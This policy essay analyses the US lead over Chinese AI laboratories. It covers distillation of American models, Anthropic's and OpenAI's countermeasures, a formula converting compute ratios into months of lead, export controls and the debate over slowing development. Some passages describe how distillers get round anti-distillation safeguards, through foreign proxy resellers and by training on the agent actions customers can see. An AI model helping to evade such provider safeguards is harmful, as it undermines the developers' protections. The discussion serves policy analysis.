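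Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because models are trained on internet text, and much of that text was written by Claude and ChatGPT. A reported remark by ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, is better evidence. Zhang banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude would "at best" keep closing the gap but make it hard to overtake. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

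American companies have started to make their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. It says early evidence points to a 90 to 99% cut in the data distillers collect, and that the measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

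Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Top listings for this access on the shopping site Taobao had 50,000 transactions, according to a House committee report quoted by ASIS International. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding ability. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action, and a competitor can train on that sequence and check the code by running it.

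Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains then come from the developer's own reinforcement learning. Beren writes from Zyphra, a company that also distils. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with a weaker model's earlier training, and that distilling at scale still takes substantial compute. Chan accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, citing original work such as DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism.

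The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months looks more like a cycle of copying and release than like independent invention. But a roughly constant ratio of US to Chinese compute would also produce a roughly constant lag, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. The lag has also varied, from four to 14 months since 2023.

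Published methods help followers too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. But leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models. After learning of a new method, a laboratory also needs time to make it work and perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so other laboratories' published results have not removed their need to run their own experiments.

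Training data gets cheaper with age. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new sets of practice problems for reinforcement learning, and vendors often sell the same sets more widely and far more cheaply months later. In an example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of the price. It gets the same training result and can spend the savings elsewhere.

A shortage of chips pushes Chinese researchers to use them more efficiently, and Chan describes several real advances. Epoch AI doubts that this favours them overall, because testing new ideas takes compute and richer laboratories can run more tests. Those laboratories also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

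### How a 16-fold advantage becomes 13 months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

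The conversion from compute to time uses the fact that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute. If both sides progress at the same rate, the lead depends on how long the frontier takes to grow by the ratio between them:

Lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the compute ratio and g is the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines more and better chips with better algorithms. IFP's figures, a ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months, imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. That is plausible, because growth would be 12-fold if developers used four times as much hardware each year and better algorithms tripled what they got from it.

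Much of the difference arises because the same ratio represents more years when a technology improves more slowly. Nvidia's Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, close to the ratio in compute between American and Chinese laboratories. But the speed of Nvidia's chips has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since the H100, and at that rate a 17.5-fold increase takes more than five years. Models improve much faster than chips because developers also buy more chips each year and use them better, so a similar ratio in compute puts models only about a year apart.

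By the same formula, if China doubled its compute and US compute stayed the same, the American lead would shrink by only a little over three months. 80,000 Hours equates distillation's 6.5 months with a fourfold increase in compute.

All of this depends heavily on the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. The Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to Just Security. Epoch AI compares individual companies, and 80,000 Hours also gives a ratio for the computing power each country makes for itself. The table applies the 13-fold growth rate to each ratio.

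| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| National shares of high-end AI compute, 2025 | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| Compute spending by Anthropic and by MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, 2025 | over 10 to 1 | 11 months or more |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| AI computing power that each country makes | 50 to 1 | 18 months |

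The laboratory ratio is the right one for IFP's purpose, because much of a country's compute serves customers or does work unrelated to the best models. The growth rate matters as much. A 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of 21 months if effective compute grew fivefold a year, but only ten months if it grew 30-fold.

The 6.5-month estimate for distillation has the weakest support. IFP calibrated it against evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which smaller models trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI examined the same kind of evidence and found that the compute saving depended heavily on the test. Matching the distilled models without distillation would have taken several times more pre-training compute on a set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times more on a mathematics set. In the formula, a hundredfold saving equals nearly 22 months, more than the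 whole lead it is supposed to reduce. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of skills, which is consistent with IFP's fourfold, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates rely on R1.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives 6.5, almost exactly the measured gap, which leaves nothing for cheaper data, published methods or clever engineering to explain. Either those add very little, or IFP underestimates the compute advantage or overestimates the effect of distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. It also thinks the measured gap understates the American lead by about two months because American companies hold models back. Adding those two months and IFP's 6.5 to the measured seven gives a gap of 15 to 16 months without drafting, somewhat above the essay's own 13 to 14.

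Other estimates are rougher. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky only that the gap would be bigger. The Institute for Law & AI argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they decide what to do about it.

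The timing of Chinese models' gains is a partial test of how much distillation helps them. scaling01 found that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, and suggested, with little confidence, that large-scale distillation began then. If that is right, Chinese models stayed within about seven months on average for more than two years without much distillation, and its effect must be smaller than IFP thinks. But DeepSeek's model was already identifying itself as ChatGPT in December 2024, a possible sign of earlier distillation, and a smaller compute gap may have helped Chinese models keep up in those years. scaling01 also lists other possible causes of the acceleration, including that laboratories can train towards well-known tests and that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies may have been lucky.

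The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much American chips help Chinese laboratories. If those chips supply two-thirds of China's compute, losing them would triple the 16-fold ratio to 48, close to the 50-to-1 ratio in what each country makes. That would add about five months to the American lead, leaving Chinese laboratories with neither American chips nor distillation about 18 months behind. This calculation could easily be off by half a year, because it mixes a forecast for 2027 with estimates for 2026. Still, it suggests Anthropic could be right that closing both loopholes would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, provided the loopholes can be closed.

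### How long a ban on tools takes to reach a model

Controls on chipmaking tools affect AI models only after a delay at each layer in between. The clearest case is the December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's stockpile of that memory was not due to run out until 2026, and the resulting shortage of accelerators would affect Chinese models later still.

China has taken longer to catch up in lithography. The American and Dutch governments have kept EUV machines out of the country since 2019, and in 2025 most of the processors in Huawei's 910C still came from TSMC.

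Substitutes for banned tools are slow to help for similar reasons. If a Chinese toolmaker delivered a good new etching machine to an advanced factory in January 2027, the factory would need 18 to 24 months to approve it for production. A wafer then takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, and a training run takes perhaps three months. Even without delays between these steps, the first model to benefit would appear between March and September 2029. *Why America Wins*, an older forecast by AI Futures Project, concluded that China could not make its own compute "quickly enough to matter by 2027".

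Controls on chips and chip rental affect AI models faster than controls on chipmaking tools. Allowing sales of finished chips can add to a developer's compute within months, and banning rentals can take compute away just as quickly. As long as American chips supply most of China's AI compute, a ban on tools has only a limited effect on Chinese models, however badly it damages SMIC. The two kinds of control depend on each other, because cutting off American chips would make Chinese developers rely on Chinese factories, and only then would the factories' weakness fully affect the developers' models.

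The short lead in models in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the equipment controls have failed, and no evidence that they will succeed. Chan thinks export controls have slowed China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry over the medium and long term. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure after that. Its reasons for expecting a wider gap include the American boom in data centres.

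### What people conclude from the size of the lead

David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", so the country should avoid regulation that slows its laboratories. He also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, to keep buyers from turning to Huawei.

80,000 Hours finds the two positions hard to reconcile. If every month counts, chip sales that shorten the lead should count too. Amazon says it cannot get enough chips to meet its own customers' demand, so other buyers would take the chips that were not sold to China. By IFP's figures, sales that doubled China's compute would shorten the US lead by about three months, or up to half of the lead Sacks cites. His argument holds only if the damage to Huawei is worth more than that in the long run, which is possible, but he has not given a figure for it. 80,000 Hours also points to a New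 York Times finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved the arrangement.

Anthropic's chief executive draws nearly the opposite lesson. Amodei (2026) argues in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", to provide "breathing room". He backs controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These policies would also protect Anthropic's sales from cheaper competitors.

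Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the essay. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small lead in models would turn into military dominance.

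The ChinaTalk essay on drafting argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than Sacks and Amodei fear. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change or might even grow. If the companies gave up part of their compute instead, the lead would shrink less than proportionally, because it depends on the logarithm of compute. On IFP's figures, giving up half would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and giving up three-quarters would shorten it by 6.5 months, about as much as the whole measured lead. So the argument holds for moderate limits but not for drastic ones.

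It also depends on distillation still working. If Anthropic's countermeasures have cut the model outputs Chinese laboratories collect for distillation by 90% or more, those laboratories are already losing most of that help, and releasing models later would deprive them of little more. The US lead would be longer to begin with, but each month of delay would shorten it by more than if distillation still worked.

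In an essay for ChinaTalk, Qian writes that several people in Washington said the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead that was, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied only "the larger, the better". Under that rule, no lead, whether seven months or 24, would be large enough to make a slowdown acceptable.
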